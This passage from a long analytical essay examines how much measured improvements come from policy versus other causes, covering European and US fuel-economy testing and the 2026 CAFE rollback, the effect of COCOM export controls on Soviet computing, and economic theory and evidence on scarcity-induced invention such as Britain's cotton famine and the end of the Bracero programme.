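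European manufacturers lowered their cars' official fuel use partly by exploiting the test. The European Union limits carbon dioxide per kilometre, which for a petrol or diesel car is nearly the same as limiting fuel per kilometre. Until 2017, its laboratory test allowed tyres, temperatures and tolerances more favourable than those in everyday driving. *From Laboratory to Road* (2018), a study by the International Council on Clean Transportation, compared the official ratings with drivers' own fuel records. Real fuel use exceeded the official figure by about 9% for cars sold in 2001 and about 39% for those sold in 2017.

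Over the same years the official average fell from about 170 to 119 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre, or 30%. Adding back the gap between official and on-road emissions gives a fall from about 185 to 165 grams, or 11%, so nearly two thirds of the recorded improvement did not happen on the road. This affects the data in the same way as leakage.

American compliance tests also use an outdated procedure fixed by law, and EPA says the results no longer reflect real driving. EPA's road estimates, which add tests at higher speeds and in hot and cold weather, are better for judging what changed.

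### Cheaper miles and extra driving

Better fuel economy makes each mile cheaper, so people may drive more. Economists call this the rebound effect. With a rebound of 10%, driving rises by about 1% when the fuel cost of a mile falls by 10%.

People drive more when their cars use less fuel per mile, which offsets some of the fuel saved. Gillingham (2020), in *The Rebound Effect and the Proposed Rollback of U.S. Fuel Economy Standards*, reviewed the American evidence and put this rebound effect at about 10%. *The Rebound Effect in Road Transport* (Dimitropoulos, Oueslati and Sintek, 2018) drew on 74 studies from many countries and found averages of 10% to 12% in the short run and 26% to 29% in the long run. New American vehicles used 29% less fuel per mile in 2024 than in 2004. A 10% rebound would reduce that saving to about 27%, and a long-run rebound of 27% would reduce it to about 22%.

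Many of these studies measure how people respond to petrol prices and assume that they respond to efficiency in the same way. That may overstate the rebound from a standard if the more efficient car is also less pleasant to drive. West, Hoekstra, Meer and Puller (2017), in *Vehicle Miles (Not) Traveled*, studied a 2009 American scheme that paid people to scrap inefficient cars. Households whose old cars just qualified bought more efficient cars than households whose cars just missed the limit, but did not drive more, apparently because the new cars were also smaller and less powerful. Rebound should therefore be smaller when manufacturers meet a standard by giving up size or power, and larger when new technology saves fuel without that sacrifice.

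### The reversal of 2025 and 2026

The United States has now removed most of the regulatory pressure on carmakers to improve fuel economy. In July 2025 Congress cut the penalty for missing a CAFE standard to zero. In February 2026 EPA abolished its separate limits on greenhouse gases from vehicles. In September the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which runs CAFE, issued *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026), which rewrites the standards for model years 2022 to 2031.

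The agency expects the new standards to produce an average of about 34.9 mpg in 2031, compared with 50.4 under the previous rule, according to Roll Call's *Trump administration cuts mileage rules for cars, light trucks* (2026). Both are compliance figures from the old laboratory tests, so they aren't comparable with EPA's 27.2. Roll Call puts the 2024 average at about 30.1 and calls the new target a modest increase. Center for Biological Diversity's *Trump Administration Sued Over Fuel Economy Rollback* (2026) says the rule would allow the 2031 fleet to be less efficient than the 2024 fleet. The two accounts conflict unless they measure 2024 differently.

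The administration says the change will cut the average cost of a new vehicle by $1,300. The agency's own analysis finds that owners will spend about $1,600 more on fuel over a vehicle's life. If both figures count future dollars the same way, the average buyer is about $300 worse off.

The new standards may not last. Environmental groups sued on 2 October (St. John, *Environmental groups sue Trump administration over eased vehicle fuel economy rules*, 2026), and a coalition of 26 states, counties and cities is also suing (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison files lawsuit challenging Trump Administration’s illegal rollback*, 2026).

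The reversal in 2026 could help separate the effect of standards from that of petrol prices, which Knittel's regression lacked the evidence to do. Standards and petrol prices both rose in the late 1970s, eased during the 1980s and 1990s, and rose again for part of the period after 2004. In 2026 the standards loosened while the closure of the Strait of Hormuz pushed petrol prices up. If manufacturers now use new technology mainly to increase power and weight despite expensive petrol, the standards were probably what made them improve fuel economy before. If fuel economy keeps rising at its recent pace, buyers and petrol prices were responsible for more of the improvement.

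Based on Knittel's coefficients, if weight and horsepower again grew as fast as they did in 1981–2004, they would reduce fuel economy by about 1.3% a year. Technical progress of 1.7% a year would slightly more than offset that, so fuel economy would barely rise.

The effects of the reversal will take years to become clear. Roll Call notes that the rule will mainly affect cars from model year 2028, and by Klier and Linn's timetable manufacturers need four or five years to change a model's weight and power. Manufacturers may also hold back if they expect a court or a later president to restore the old standards, which is why Lucas objected to inferring a permanent response from a temporary policy. Plug-in vehicles make the effects even harder to isolate. The battery-electric share of new vehicles had already fallen from 10% in 2023 to 7% in 2024, before the reversal, and without plug-in models,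 fuel economy would have fallen over 2019–24 at seven of the largest manufacturers.

The categories may change too. In its December 2025 proposal, NHTSA planned to reclassify cars and trucks from model year 2028, according to Hydrogen Fuel Cell Partnership's *NHTSA Proposed Rule Light Duty Vehicle Corporate Average Fuel Economy Standards*. The final rule also amends the classification. Moving a small SUV from the truck class to the car class can lower the average fuel economy of both classes without changing any vehicle. Comparisons over time will therefore need to cover the whole fleet or the same types of vehicle, as EPA does when it applies current definitions to its historical data.

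## What did Western export controls do to Soviet computing?

From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet Union, including computers and the equipment to make them. The Soviet Union built nearly all of its own computers, unlike oil importers in the 1970s and Germany in 2022, which lost an input they bought from abroad. In the early 1970s the Soviet Union had about 8,500 computers in use and had imported only about 200 from the West. The controls could therefore do harm mainly by making Soviet computers later, slower and less reliable than they would otherwise have been.

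### What COCOM restricted

The allies coordinated their controls through COCOM, whose members were the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan. Lind and Mastanduno (2025) explain in *Hard Then, Harder Now* that COCOM rested on an informal agreement, not a treaty. Officials met regularly in Paris to negotiate lists of banned goods, which covered computers, software, telecommunications equipment and metalworking machinery. A government that wanted to sell a listed item could ask for an exception if the item had lost its military importance or was unlikely to have a military use.

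At first the export control lists mainly covered finished products. In 1976 a panel advising the US Defense Department argued in the Bucy Report that the know-how to design and manufacture a product mattered more than the product. The panel wanted controls even on computers for commercial use, because experience with them would prepare Soviet users to exploit advanced technology. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the United States pressed its partners to tighten restrictions on personal computers too.

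COCOM's members required approval for sales of computers above a performance limit. In the 1980s they measured performance by "processing data rate", the number of bits of instructions and data that a processor could handle per second. They raised the limit sharply in 1990, as communist governments fell in Eastern Europe. In 1991 they switched to millions of theoretical operations per second (Mtops) and set the limit at 12.5. Two years later President Clinton proposed raising it to 500, a fortyfold increase due in large part to the end of the Cold War as well as to faster computers.

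A fixed export limit becomes stricter as computers improve. If the best commercial machines get 30% faster every year and the limit doesn't change for eight years, a machine at the limit goes from matching the best to running at about an eighth of their speed. Meanwhile, ordinary products improve until they reach the limit. By the 1980s, US officials were defending controls on personal computers that, as *The Economist* remarked, anybody could buy in a thousand places.

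### From the BESM-6 to copies of IBM

The Soviet government was slow to recognize the value of computers. Goodman's *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (1979) dates a major political, military and economic reassessment of their value to the late 1950s, and finds that Soviet views took another dozen years to move much closer to those of other developed countries. Part of the gap therefore came from low demand rather than export controls.

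Soviet engineers could nevertheless design good machines. The best known is the BESM-6, which Sergei Lebedev's team developed at the Institute of Precision Mechanics and Computer Technology in Moscow. It went into production in the late 1960s and ran at about a million operations per second. But Soviet institutes designed many families of computers that couldn't run each other's programs, so users of each family had to write most of their software themselves.

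In the late 1960s the Soviet government decided that its main line of general-purpose computers would copy the IBM System/360, the leading American family. Lebedev and some other designers objected. The Soviet Union and its East European allies developed the copies together as the Unified System, or ES in its Russian initials, also known as Ryad ("series"). The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) described this as a low-risk decision that saved much of the cost of research and most of the cost of developing software. By 1984 CIA analysts believed the Soviet bloc was using most of the system software IBM had released before 1978.

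Engineers copied smaller machines and components too. The SM-3 and SM-4 minicomputers could run programs for the American PDP-11 without modification. Copies of six Western microprocessors appeared four to seven years after the originals. Soviet designers had to adapt the copies to their own factories, so they were not exact duplicates. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR*, a study of the ES machines, shows diagrams of Soviet circuits beside those of Texas Instruments.

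The copying programme started slowly, with Soviet factories first delivering ES machines seven to eight years after IBM's equivalents. Engineers had intended the ES-1060 for the first generation, but its fast circuits overheated and it slipped into the second. When Soviet users first received it in 1978, it was the most powerful ES machine, yet it ran at about a million operations per second, a speed the Soviet-designed BESM-6 had offered a decade earlier. Operations per second is a crude measure, though, and the ES-1060 could run IBM software while the BESM-6 could not.

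### How much Western technology got through?

Soviet buyers obtained a great deal of restricted technology, although estimates of its value are rough. COCOM's members granted thousands of exceptions a year during détente in the 1970s. A CIA official said in the early 1980s that the Soviets had also illegally acquired hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of equipment for designing and making microelectronics. The National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem* reviewed the intelligence and agreed that the Soviet effort to acquire Western technology was very large and often effective.

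In 1982 the CIA's deputy director said that about 75% of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands had come through Soviet intelligence services. That share shows that the controls blocked many open sales, but it doesn't measure how much Soviet engineers gained from what they obtained.

According to Lind and Mastanduno, the US Defense Department estimated that Soviet acquisitions cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 in the mid-1980s. The later figure matches the CIA's 1985 estimate for microprocessors, but the earlier one looks too high, because the oldest Soviet microprocessors on the CIA's list date from 1976, five years after Intel introduced the first American one. The department may have counted production quality as well as first appearance, but it was also arguing for tighter controls and had a reason to stress the harm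 from leakage.

The most powerful machines were much harder to get. In a May 1986 report that Smith introduces in *CIA's Analysis of Soviet Science and Technology*, CIA analysts believed that the Soviet Union had acquired American machines up to the class of the VAX, a large minicomputer, but probably nothing faster. It had no Cray-1, a supercomputer available to American buyers since 1976. Leakage therefore narrowed the gap in chips and small computers more than in scientific computing.

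### How far behind was the Soviet Union?

The CIA usually measured the gap as the number of years between the first deliveries of equivalent products to American and Soviet customers. The table gives its 1985 estimates, except for supercomputers, where the estimates come from the 1986 report.

| Technology | Soviet lag, years |
|---|---|
| Semiconductor memory | 3–5 |
| Microprocessors | 4–6 |
| 16-bit minicomputers | 4–6 |
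| Large multi-user and real-time software | 5–10 |
| Mainframes | 7–8 |
| High-performance magnetic disks | About 10 |
| Supercomputers | About 10 |
| Magnetic tape drives | 18 |

Dates of first delivery understate the Soviet lag, because they ignore how many machines Soviet factories made and how well they worked. The CIA analysts thought including quantity, quality and value for money would add about four years to the lag in mainframes, making it 11 or 12. In 1979 Soviet producers hoped to make 1,000 SM minicomputers a year by 1982. By the end of 1981, users around the world had almost 100,000 PDP-11s. Companies outside the communist countries shipped about 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the analysts suspected that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller.

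Counts of whole computers show a similar gap. The figures for 1955–70 come from the CIA's *Production of Computers in the USSR* (1971).

| Digital computers | Soviet Union | United States | Soviet number as a share of American |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made in 1955–69 | 5,200 | 90,000 | 6% |
| Made in 1970 | 800 | 16,000 | 5% |
| Made in 1972 | 1,300 | Over 20,000 | Under 6.5% |
| In use, early 1970s | 8,500 | Over 100,000 | Under 8.5% |

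These counts treat a small office machine and a large scientific one as equal, so the CIA also tried to estimate total computing power. *Total Soviet Computing Power*, a September 1986 memorandum listed in the index to the CIA's *The Princeton Collection* (2001), put Soviet general-purpose computing at about 10% of the American total and scientific computing at about 1%.

The two kinds of estimate are roughly consistent. If total American computing grew by 40% a year, a country with a tenth of it would be about seven years behind the United States, and a country with a hundredth would be almost 14 years behind. The CIA estimated lags of 7–8 years for mainframes and about 10 for supercomputers. The 40% growth rate is an assumption, and with faster growth the same shares would imply shorter lags.

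The CIA's evidence was also limited on some points. Its analysts had no direct access to a second-generation ES computer and took its specifications from published sources, which they considered too optimistic. They judged military computers largely from civilian ones. Their figures are good enough to show that the gap was large, but too imprecise to tell whether the true share was 7% or 13%.

Soviet users had more computing each year, though much less than their American counterparts. The 1986 report in Smith's volume predicted that within 10 to 15 years the best Soviet institutes would probably have equipment as good as that of the best American national laboratories in 1986. German factories, by contrast, had to use less gas than before.

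### Did Soviet users get more from less?

The Soviet economy had a tenth of America's general-purpose computing, and at first sight it also used much less per dollar of output. In the 1980s the CIA put Soviet GDP at a little over half of America's, which implies that the Soviet economy used less than a fifth as much computing per dollar. Later economists thought the CIA had overestimated Soviet GDP. If it was really a third of America's, the Soviet figure rises to about 30%.

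But low computing intensity doesn't show that Soviet programmers were efficient. A factory that keeps its accounts by hand also uses little computing per dollar of output. To show that users got more out of each unit of computing, one would need examples of the same work done with less computing and no extra labour or delay. Such examples exist only for particular machines, methods and tasks.

Soviet designers tried to make up for slow components by running many in parallel. Wolcott (1993), in *Soviet Advanced Technology*, describes a proliferation of high-performance projects between 1978 and 1985 and sorts them into nine groups, six of them academic. The most ambitious industrial design was the Elbrus, from the institute that had built the BESM-6.

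The Elbrus-1 could in principle have up to ten processors. According to a Soviet brochure, one processor ran at 1.5 million operations per second and ten ran at 12 million, so ten did the work of eight. The CIA thought these speeds optimistic. A source told the agency in 1982 that every Elbrus-1 he knew of had one processor, except for one machine with two. The analysts suspected that the designers lacked an operating system that could manage more processors.

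Even a working ten-processor Elbrus would have had trouble getting data from its disks fast enough. Western engineers believed that without better disks, a system running above about 5 million operations per second would spend much of its time waiting for data. Soviet disks were a decade behind, and the CIA thought they were already limiting the Elbrus-1. Adding processors could make up for slow processors, but not for slow disks or missing software.

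The PS-2000, a parallel machine with up to 64 simple processors, is an example of this approach. The Soviet press reported very high speeds for it, but the CIA found a Soviet article with a more modest claim more believable. According to that article, the PS-2000 solved a modelling problem in half the time an ordinary minicomputer needed.

A standard formula, Amdahl's law, shows why 64 processors might only double the speed. If a share p of the work can run on n processors at once, each as fast as the original, then:

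speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

With 64 processors, a speed-up of 2 means that only about 51% of the work ran in parallel. If programmers had raised that share to 90%, the speed-up would have been nearly 9. This calculation is illustrative, because the processors weren't identical to the minicomputer's and the machine in the test may have had fewer than 64. It still explains why Wolcott could count the PS-2000 as a success while the CIA doubted its advertised speed. Such a machine can do very well on work that repeats the same operation over large amounts of data.

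The M-10, which Mikhail Kartsev designed at another Moscow institute, saved computing in a different way. Its control unit could change the number of active processors to suit the precision a calculation needed, so a user who accepted shorter, less precise numbers could process more of them at once on the same hardware. The American Illiac IV could do something similar, so a shortage of computers was not necessary to produce this feature.

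Soviet mathematicians invented several methods that greatly reduce the computation a problem requires. In 1960 Anatoly Karatsuba found a faster way to multiply large numbers. Multiplying two 1,024-digit numbers takes about a million single-digit multiplications by the school method and about 59,000 by Karatsuba's. In 1961 Radii Fedorenko published an early form of the multigrid method, which solves physics equations on a grid of points by finding a rough solution on a coarse grid and using it to correct the solution on a fine one. On a square grid of 10,000 points, a simple method needs on the order of 100 million updates, while the work in multigrid grows only in proportion to the number of points.

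There is only weak evidence that the shortage of computers led to such methods. Karatsuba was responding to a conjecture by the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov that no faster method existed. The methods were published, so Americans could use them too. Multigrid spread widely only after Achi Brandt developed it in Israel in the 1970s. The CIA analysts in Smith's volume considered Soviet contributions to theoretical computer science few, apart from algorithms, and thought that the Soviet Union had not exploited those algorithms at home.

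Chess is one of the few tasks in which Soviet and American output can be compared directly. The Soviet program Kaissa won all four of its games at the first world computer chess championship in 1974, although its strongest American rival, Chess 4.0, used a faster computer. This is evidence of good programming, but from only four games. Kaissa also ran on a British ICL computer, not a Soviet one, and an American program won the next championship in 1977.

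The evidence suggests that Soviet weapons developers substituted other inputs for computing. According to the 1986 report in Smith's volume, they couldn't model weapons well on computers, so they ran more physical tests and employed larger teams of engineers. They took longer and spent more, and still accepted lower performance and reliability. These trade-offs worked in some fields, such as the design of re-entry vehicles, which carry warheads back through the atmosphere, but in others the lack of computing severely hindered progress.

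The Soviet Union used less computing per missile but more tests, engineers and years, much as the tile factory saved fuel by using more labour and insulation. It could afford this because it was willing to spend heavily on weapons. According to another report in the same collection, it delivered about 50,000 tanks and 9,600 strategic ballistic missiles in the two decades before 1986.

Soviet designers also favoured simple weapons built from proven parts, which needed less computing. An intelligence estimate from the 1960s attributed this largely to a conservative philosophy, and partly to weak manufacturing. In 1985 the CIA still couldn't say whether designers kept their computing demands modest by preference or because they knew their computers' limits, and thought both were probably true.

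Soviet designers sometimes compensated for unreliable parts by using more computers. Soviet intercontinental missiles carried three guidance computers, while American Minuteman and MX missiles carried one. Individual computers failed during Soviet test flights, but the CIA knew of no test that had failed because the whole computer system did. Using three unreliable computers in place of one reliable one could work if the task was small enough and the state would pay for all three.

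The government protected the armed forces and other priority users by leaving everyone else short. In 1985 the CIA believed there were enough computers for important projects that needed only a few, while other users and the Soviet Union's allies faced shortages and delays. A CIA study of enterprise computing reported that most enterprises without their own computerised management systems relied on limited services, such as tabulating and sorting machines in regional statistical offices. The CIA's *The Soviet Computer Literacy Program* (1985) noted that the main stage of the effort to teach computing would not begin until the 1990s.

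Rationing like this lowers average computing intensity without improving anyone's methods. It also makes the Soviet Union look more resourceful than it was, because records of missiles and special-purpose machines survive, while nobody counted the factory plans that managers never optimised. There is no good measure of Soviet computers' output. To say whether Soviet users got more from each operation, we would need to compare the same tasks, at the same quality, in both countries. The available figures are mostly for machine numbers, speeds and delays, which measure the input.

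### Was it the controls?

Lind and Mastanduno think export controls mattered less than the Soviet economic system. They argue that Soviet industry obtained much of the technology it needed, but couldn't absorb it, spread it or turn it into products. In their words, the country was "thwarted less by CoCom than by itself". Managers earned rewards for meeting production quotas, and trying a new process could make them fall short. Innovations in the military sector rarely reached civilian industry.

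The CIA listed similar causes in 1985. Planners couldn't adjust quickly when a design changed, so critical components ran short. Secrecy kept institutes from learning about each other's work, so they duplicated it. Some institutes designed products that factories couldn't make without a redesign. Customers got poor installation, slow repairs and little chance to report problems. Some officials also feared that widespread computers would weaken the state's control over information. The list concentrates on problems inside the Soviet Union, although one might have expected an American agency to credit American policy.

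A factory in Yerevan, Armenia, is a rare test of what happened when the Soviet Union obtained the equipment it wanted. A Japanese company sold it a complete plant for making plated-wire memory, which resists radiation and keeps its data without power, along with enough documentation to build more. The company handed over the plant in December 1976. The plant was rated at 120 million bits a year but made fewer than 8 million in its first 18 months, under 5% of its capacity. According to the CIA's information, the cause was the poor quality of Soviet metals, not the Japanese machines. By then the technology was also out of date, since the Japanese company stopped making it the same year.

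Software leaked more easily than anything else, because one copy could be duplicated without limit, whereas a team needed one to four years to copy a microprocessor. Yet the CIA put the Soviet lag in software for large multi-user and real-time systems at 5 to 10 years, longer than for microprocessors or memory, which suggests that access was not the main obstacle. Soviet programmers were badly paid, had poor tools and got little feedback from users. Slow hardware also held them back, so controls may still explain part of this lag.

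The Soviet Union announced a 200-megabyte disk drive about ten years after IBM's equivalent. Bulgaria, which also faced COCOM restrictions, began making a comparable drive in small numbers about four years before the Soviet announcement, so something other than the controls delayed the Soviet drive by several years. The comparison is imperfect because the Soviet bloc divided up production, and Soviet planners may have felt less urgency if Bulgaria could supply the drives.

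Soviet industry also struggled to apply its own inventions. CIA analysts judged in 1986 that Soviet research in laser chemistry, which uses lasers to steer chemical reactions, equalled or surpassed American research in most areas. The United States still led in industrial applications. The analysts in Smith's collection blamed poor cooperation between Soviet institutes and industry, and explicitly ruled out technical limits. The problem predated COCOM. The US Office of Technology Assessment's *Western Technology in Soviet Union* (1979) describes Russian rulers since Peter the Great importing foreign know-how to make up for weak innovation at home.

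### What copying cost

Some historians and engineers blame the Soviet lag on the decision to copy IBM. A country that starts copying a machine when it goes on sale can't catch up, because the original maker will have a newer machine by the time the copy is finished. Lind and Mastanduno cite the historian Chris Miller for this argument about Soviet chips. If computers get 30% faster for the same price every year, a copy that arrives seven years late offers about a sixth of the performance of a new machine at the same price.

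Native designs also lagged. The Elbrus-1 was more original than the ES machines, although its structure resembled that of an American Burroughs computer first delivered in 1970. Its full ten-processor version was meant to perform 12 million operations per second around 1980, when the Cray-1 could already exceed 100 million. Its successor, the Elbrus-2, was supposed to reach 100 million, but a Soviet scientist said in September 1983 that factories had not yet made any. Wolcott describes the Elbrus's "long road from conception to production."

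Both kinds of machine relied on the same slow, unreliable circuits and the same poor disks, so a different choice in the late 1960s would probably not have closed the gap. It might have preserved more design skill, but it would have required writing all the software that the ES machines took from IBM. The decision looks like a reasonable response to a weak industry, but it made that industry harder to improve.

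Soviet factories also learned more slowly because they made hundreds of times fewer microprocessors than American ones. American manufacturers attributed much of their progress to very large volumes, which quickly reveal which steps spoil the most chips. Soviet planners kept output low by ordering few chips, because few products used them, and COCOM limited access to the equipment and markets that might have raised it.

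### The case that controls worked

The best evidence that the controls slowed Soviet computing comes from supercomputers, which Soviet buyers could not get. The 1986 CIA report estimated that unrestricted access to Western supercomputer technology might halve the time the Soviet Union needed to develop its own supercomputers. CIA analysts also suspected that the Soviet Union boasted about fast computers partly to make Western restrictions look pointless. The estimate is a forecast by an agency that favoured restrictions, but it concerns a specific technology, and the agency said elsewhere that most of the Soviet lag had domestic causes.

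Other experts gave COCOM some credit. Maurice Mountain, who had run the Defense Department's export-control work, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. Lind and Mastanduno take much of their evidence for domestic failure from the economist Philip Hanson's work on Soviet industry, but Hanson concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military power. He thought it delayed Soviet progress, which is compatible with the view that Soviet industry would have lagged anyway.

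The argument that Soviet industry could steal Western technology but not use it conflicts with the Defense Department's estimate that acquisitions cut the American lead in microelectronics by about six years. If the estimate was right, Soviet engineers did absorb a lot of Western technology, and stricter controls would have slowed them. If they couldn't absorb it, leakage did little harm, but the controls also did little good. Their ability to absorb it probably varied by technology. Soviet engineers could copy a chip but struggled far more to make it in large numbers.

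Whether COCOM succeeded also depends on its aim. It didn't stop the Soviet Union from competing with the United States as a military power for four decades. If the aim was to preserve a Western lead in computing, the lead survived, but Soviet domestic problems might have preserved it anyway. Lind and Mastanduno conclude that the effect of the controls is hard to separate from these other causes, which is fair, though they sound more certain when they describe the country as thwarting itself.

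Export controls and Soviet planning also made each other's effects worse. A Western firm that couldn't buy a component from one supplier could usually find another, but a Soviet factory had only the one the plan assigned. An embargo therefore does more damage to an economy that is bad at finding replacements, so the lag can't be divided into a percentage for each cause. The controls probably added a few years to the lag in supercomputers and chipmaking equipment, while Soviet organisation probably accounts for most of the shortage among ordinary users.

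In April 1987 Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev called supercomputers a top priority for science and the economy, according to *Scientific Computing in the Soviet Union*. If reform had improved management while the controls stayed in place, it might have shown how far Soviet computing could catch up. But central planning collapsed within a few years, along with the state budgets that paid for the machines, and COCOM relaxed its limits at almost the same time.

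## When does scarcity produce inventions that save the scarce input?

American energy-saving technology improved faster after 1973, but expensive oil was only one of many changes in that decade. Soviet engineers, who were short of computers, produced few methods that anyone can trace to the shortage. To test whether scarcity causes invention, economists look for an input that suddenly became scarce for reasons unrelated to invention, then compare inventions related to that input with inventions that the scarcity should not have affected.

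Hicks conjectured in 1932 that inventors try to save an input that has become expensive, and economic historians have used this idea to explain which countries industrialised first. H. J. Habakkuk argued in 1962 that American manufacturers mechanised faster than British ones in the nineteenth century because they had fewer workers to hire. Robert Allen made a similar argument about the spinning jenny and the water frame. These machines spread quickly in Britain, where wages were high, and slowly in France and India, where they saved less money.

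Acemoglu (2010), in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*, points out that scarcity can also discourage invention. If workers are scarce, fewer are available to use a new machine, and high wages cut the profits of the firms that might buy it. In the most common models of economic growth, scarce labour therefore slows technical progress.

### Price against market size

When an input becomes scarce, its price rises, so a machine that gets more out of each unit is worth more. But there are fewer units to use the machine on, so the market for it is smaller. Acemoglu (2002), in *Directed Technical Change*, calls these the price effect and the market size effect.

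The elasticity of substitution, σ, determines which effect is stronger. Let Q be the quantity of the scarce input relative to the other input, and P its relative price. With existing technology, P is proportional to Q^(−1/σ). In Acemoglu's model, the reward for inventing something that makes the scarce input more productive, relative to the reward for doing the same for the other input, is proportional to what users spend on each, which is P × Q. Therefore:

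relative reward ∝ Q^(−1/σ) · Q = Q^((σ−1)/σ)

Suppose the relative supply of the input halves. If σ is 0.5, its price quadruples and spending on it doubles, so inventors turn towards the input. If σ is 1, its price doubles and spending stays the same. If σ is 2, its price rises 41% and spending falls 29%, so inventors turn to the substitute.

When an input becomes scarce, inventors find ways to get more out of each unit if the elasticity of substitution between it and the alternative is below 1, and they improve the alternative if the elasticity is above 1. Either way, users end up less dependent on the scarce input. Acemoglu showed that, under quite general conditions, new technology favours whichever input has become more plentiful.

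That result concerns the direction of invention. Acemoglu (2010) examines whether scarcity also increases the total amount of invention. Scarce labour encourages invention if new technology makes an extra worker less valuable, as when machines take over tasks that people used to do, and discourages it if new technology makes an extra worker more valuable. With a Cobb–Douglas function, where σ is 1, scarcity always discourages invention.

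Suppose a technology multiplies the work each unit of an input can do, and doubling all inputs doubles output. Under Acemoglu's condition, scarcity then encourages invention if the input's share of cost and its elasticity of substitution add up to less than 1. If labour makes up 60% of cost, the elasticity has to be below 0.4. If an input makes up 4% of cost, as energy did in Germany, any elasticity below 0.96 is enough. Scarcity is therefore most likely to prompt invention when the input is a small share of cost and hard to replace.

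The rule assumes that someone can profit from selling the technology, or that firms learn from each other. If each firm picks the best technique available to it and nobody else gains from its choice, scarcity can still change which technique it picks. But the change can't count as progress, because the firm could have used the new technique before and had good reason not to.

*The Direction of Technical Change in Capital-Resource Economies*, by Di Maria and Valente (2006), applies the theory to a nonrenewable resource, such as a mineral deposit. They assume an elasticity below 1 and let scientists move freely between saving the resource and making capital more productive. On the path of steady growth, all technical progress saves the resource. This result supports Hicks on the direction of invention but doesn't guarantee that invention will be fast enough to sustain consumption. In most models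 of this type, that requires resource-saving progress to be at least as fast as the rate at which people discount the future.

### Britain's cotton shortage, 1861–65

Cotton textiles were Britain's largest export in 1860, and the southern United States supplied 77% of the raw cotton. India supplied 17%, and Brazil and Egypt about 3% each. After the American Civil War began in April 1861, the Union navy blockaded the southern ports. British textile output dropped by as much as half, and hundreds of thousands of mill workers lost their jobs or had their hours cut.

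Mills turned to Indian cotton, whose share of imports rose to 34% in 1861 and 74% in 1862. It was hard to use because its small seeds clung to the fibres, and the saw gin, which Americans used to remove seeds from their own cotton, cut up the Indian fibres. Middlemen also added dirt and salt water to make the bales heavier. Hanlon (2014), in *Necessity is the Mother of Invention*, identifies three kinds of machine that dealt with these problems: gins, machines that open and beat the cotton, and the dirt-removing parts of carding machines, which comb the fibres.

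Hanlon counted British patents for these three technologies from 1855 to 1876 and compared them with patents for 19 other technologies used to prepare and spin cotton. Before the war, the three made up 4–6% of the patents in the group. Their share rose above 15% during the war, peaked in 1863, and fell back to 6% by 1867. Hanlon estimates that wartime patenting in the three was about three times what the other 19 would imply. The result remains statistically significant under a very cautious test, which matters because only three technologies were affected.

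Many patents are worthless, so Hanlon also counted only those whose owners paid a fee after three years to keep them in force, which fewer than a fifth did. The number of these patents in the three categories nearly quadrupled relative to other categories, although this estimate is less certain and fails the most cautious test.

Patents for cleaning parts on carding machines rose first, because engineers could fit these parts to machines already in the mills. The machine maker Dobson & Barlow received 53 wartime orders to alter at least 1,085 existing carding machines. Patents for gins took longer to rise and peaked in 1863–64. British engineers had little experience with gins, since Americans made their own and Indians used simple hand-operated devices. Dobson & Barlow's surviving records from the months before the war show no gin sales, but the company then went through four gin designs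 in about four years.

### How much cotton did the inventions save?

Inventors did little to save American cotton, the input that had become scarce. Mills wasted about 10% of non-Indian cotton both before and after the war. Hanlon estimates that waste of Indian cotton, the substitute, fell from 22% of its weight in 1862 to between 15.5% and 17.9% in 1866–68. This fits the theory if American and Indian cotton were close substitutes. An earlier study by Douglas Irwin estimated the elasticity of substitution between them at 1.96, and Hanlon's own imprecise estimates are above 5.5.

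Cutting waste by up to 30% reduced the raw cotton needed per pound of yarn by only 5–8%. A mill needs 1.28 pounds of raw cotton to make a pound of yarn at 22% waste, and 1.18 to 1.22 pounds at 15.5–17.9% waste. Savings of this size could not have made up for a shortage that halved output. The industry recovered when cotton imports did, almost immediately after the war.

Even the 5–8% may not all be due to better machines. Hanlon assumes that Indian cotton caused the whole rise in waste between 1860 and 1862. Waste also includes dirt in the bales, and a Bombay newspaper complained in April 1862 that high prices were encouraging sellers to adulterate their cotton. If sellers adulterated it less when prices fell after 1865, recorded waste would have dropped even without better machines.

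Prices are separate evidence that Indian cotton became more useful. By early 1862, its price relative to comparable American cotton had fallen to its lowest level of the period, as expected when mills had to use so much more of it. The relative price began to recover in October 1862, and from 1863 until 1874 it stayed at or above its pre-war level, even though Indian cotton remained unusually plentiful. It was about the same in 1866, when Britain received 1.87 million bales of Indian cotton, as in 1858, when a rebellion in India had cut shipments to 361,000 bales.

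Brazilian and Egyptian cotton also became more plentiful relative to American cotton, but their markets were too small to attract many inventors. Their relative prices stayed low for as long as they remained plentiful, apart from a rise for Egyptian cotton after poor harvests in 1865–67. This contrast with Indian cotton makes it hard to attribute the recovery in the Indian price to something that affected every substitute for American cotton.

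However, the price recovery began a year or so before gin patents peaked, which casts some doubt on whether better machines caused it. Hanlon replies that many carding patents already existed by then, that merchants could store cotton for up to a year, and that they probably expected better machines. That is plausible, but it means the early part of the recovery reflects traders' expectations rather than what the machines could already do. Hanlon also can't rule out that engineers improved the machines by making more of them, which would produce the same pattern without any deliberate search.

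Expectations probably mattered for inventors too. Many people in Britain thought the American South could not grow as much cotton without slavery, so the wartime shortage looked as if it might last. *The Economist* wrote in August 1862 that southern cotton might be scarcer and more expensive "for some time to come and perhaps for ever". An inventor who expected a quick peace would have had much less reason to design a new gin.

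### Farm workers after 1964

In the next case, inventors had mostly designed the machines before the shortage. Under the Bracero programme, which began in 1942, Mexican workers took seasonal jobs on American farms. The US government ended the programme in late 1964, excluding almost half a million workers, to improve wages and jobs for domestic farm workers.

Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2018), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, compared states that had relied heavily on braceros with states that had used few or none, to test whether losing these workers raised farm wages. If farmers had kept growing the same crops in the same way, wages should have risen most in the states that had relied most on braceros. The study detected no effect on farm wages or on the employment of U.S. workers. This doesn't prove that the effect was zero, but the data contradicted the prediction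 for farms that kept their crops and methods unchanged.

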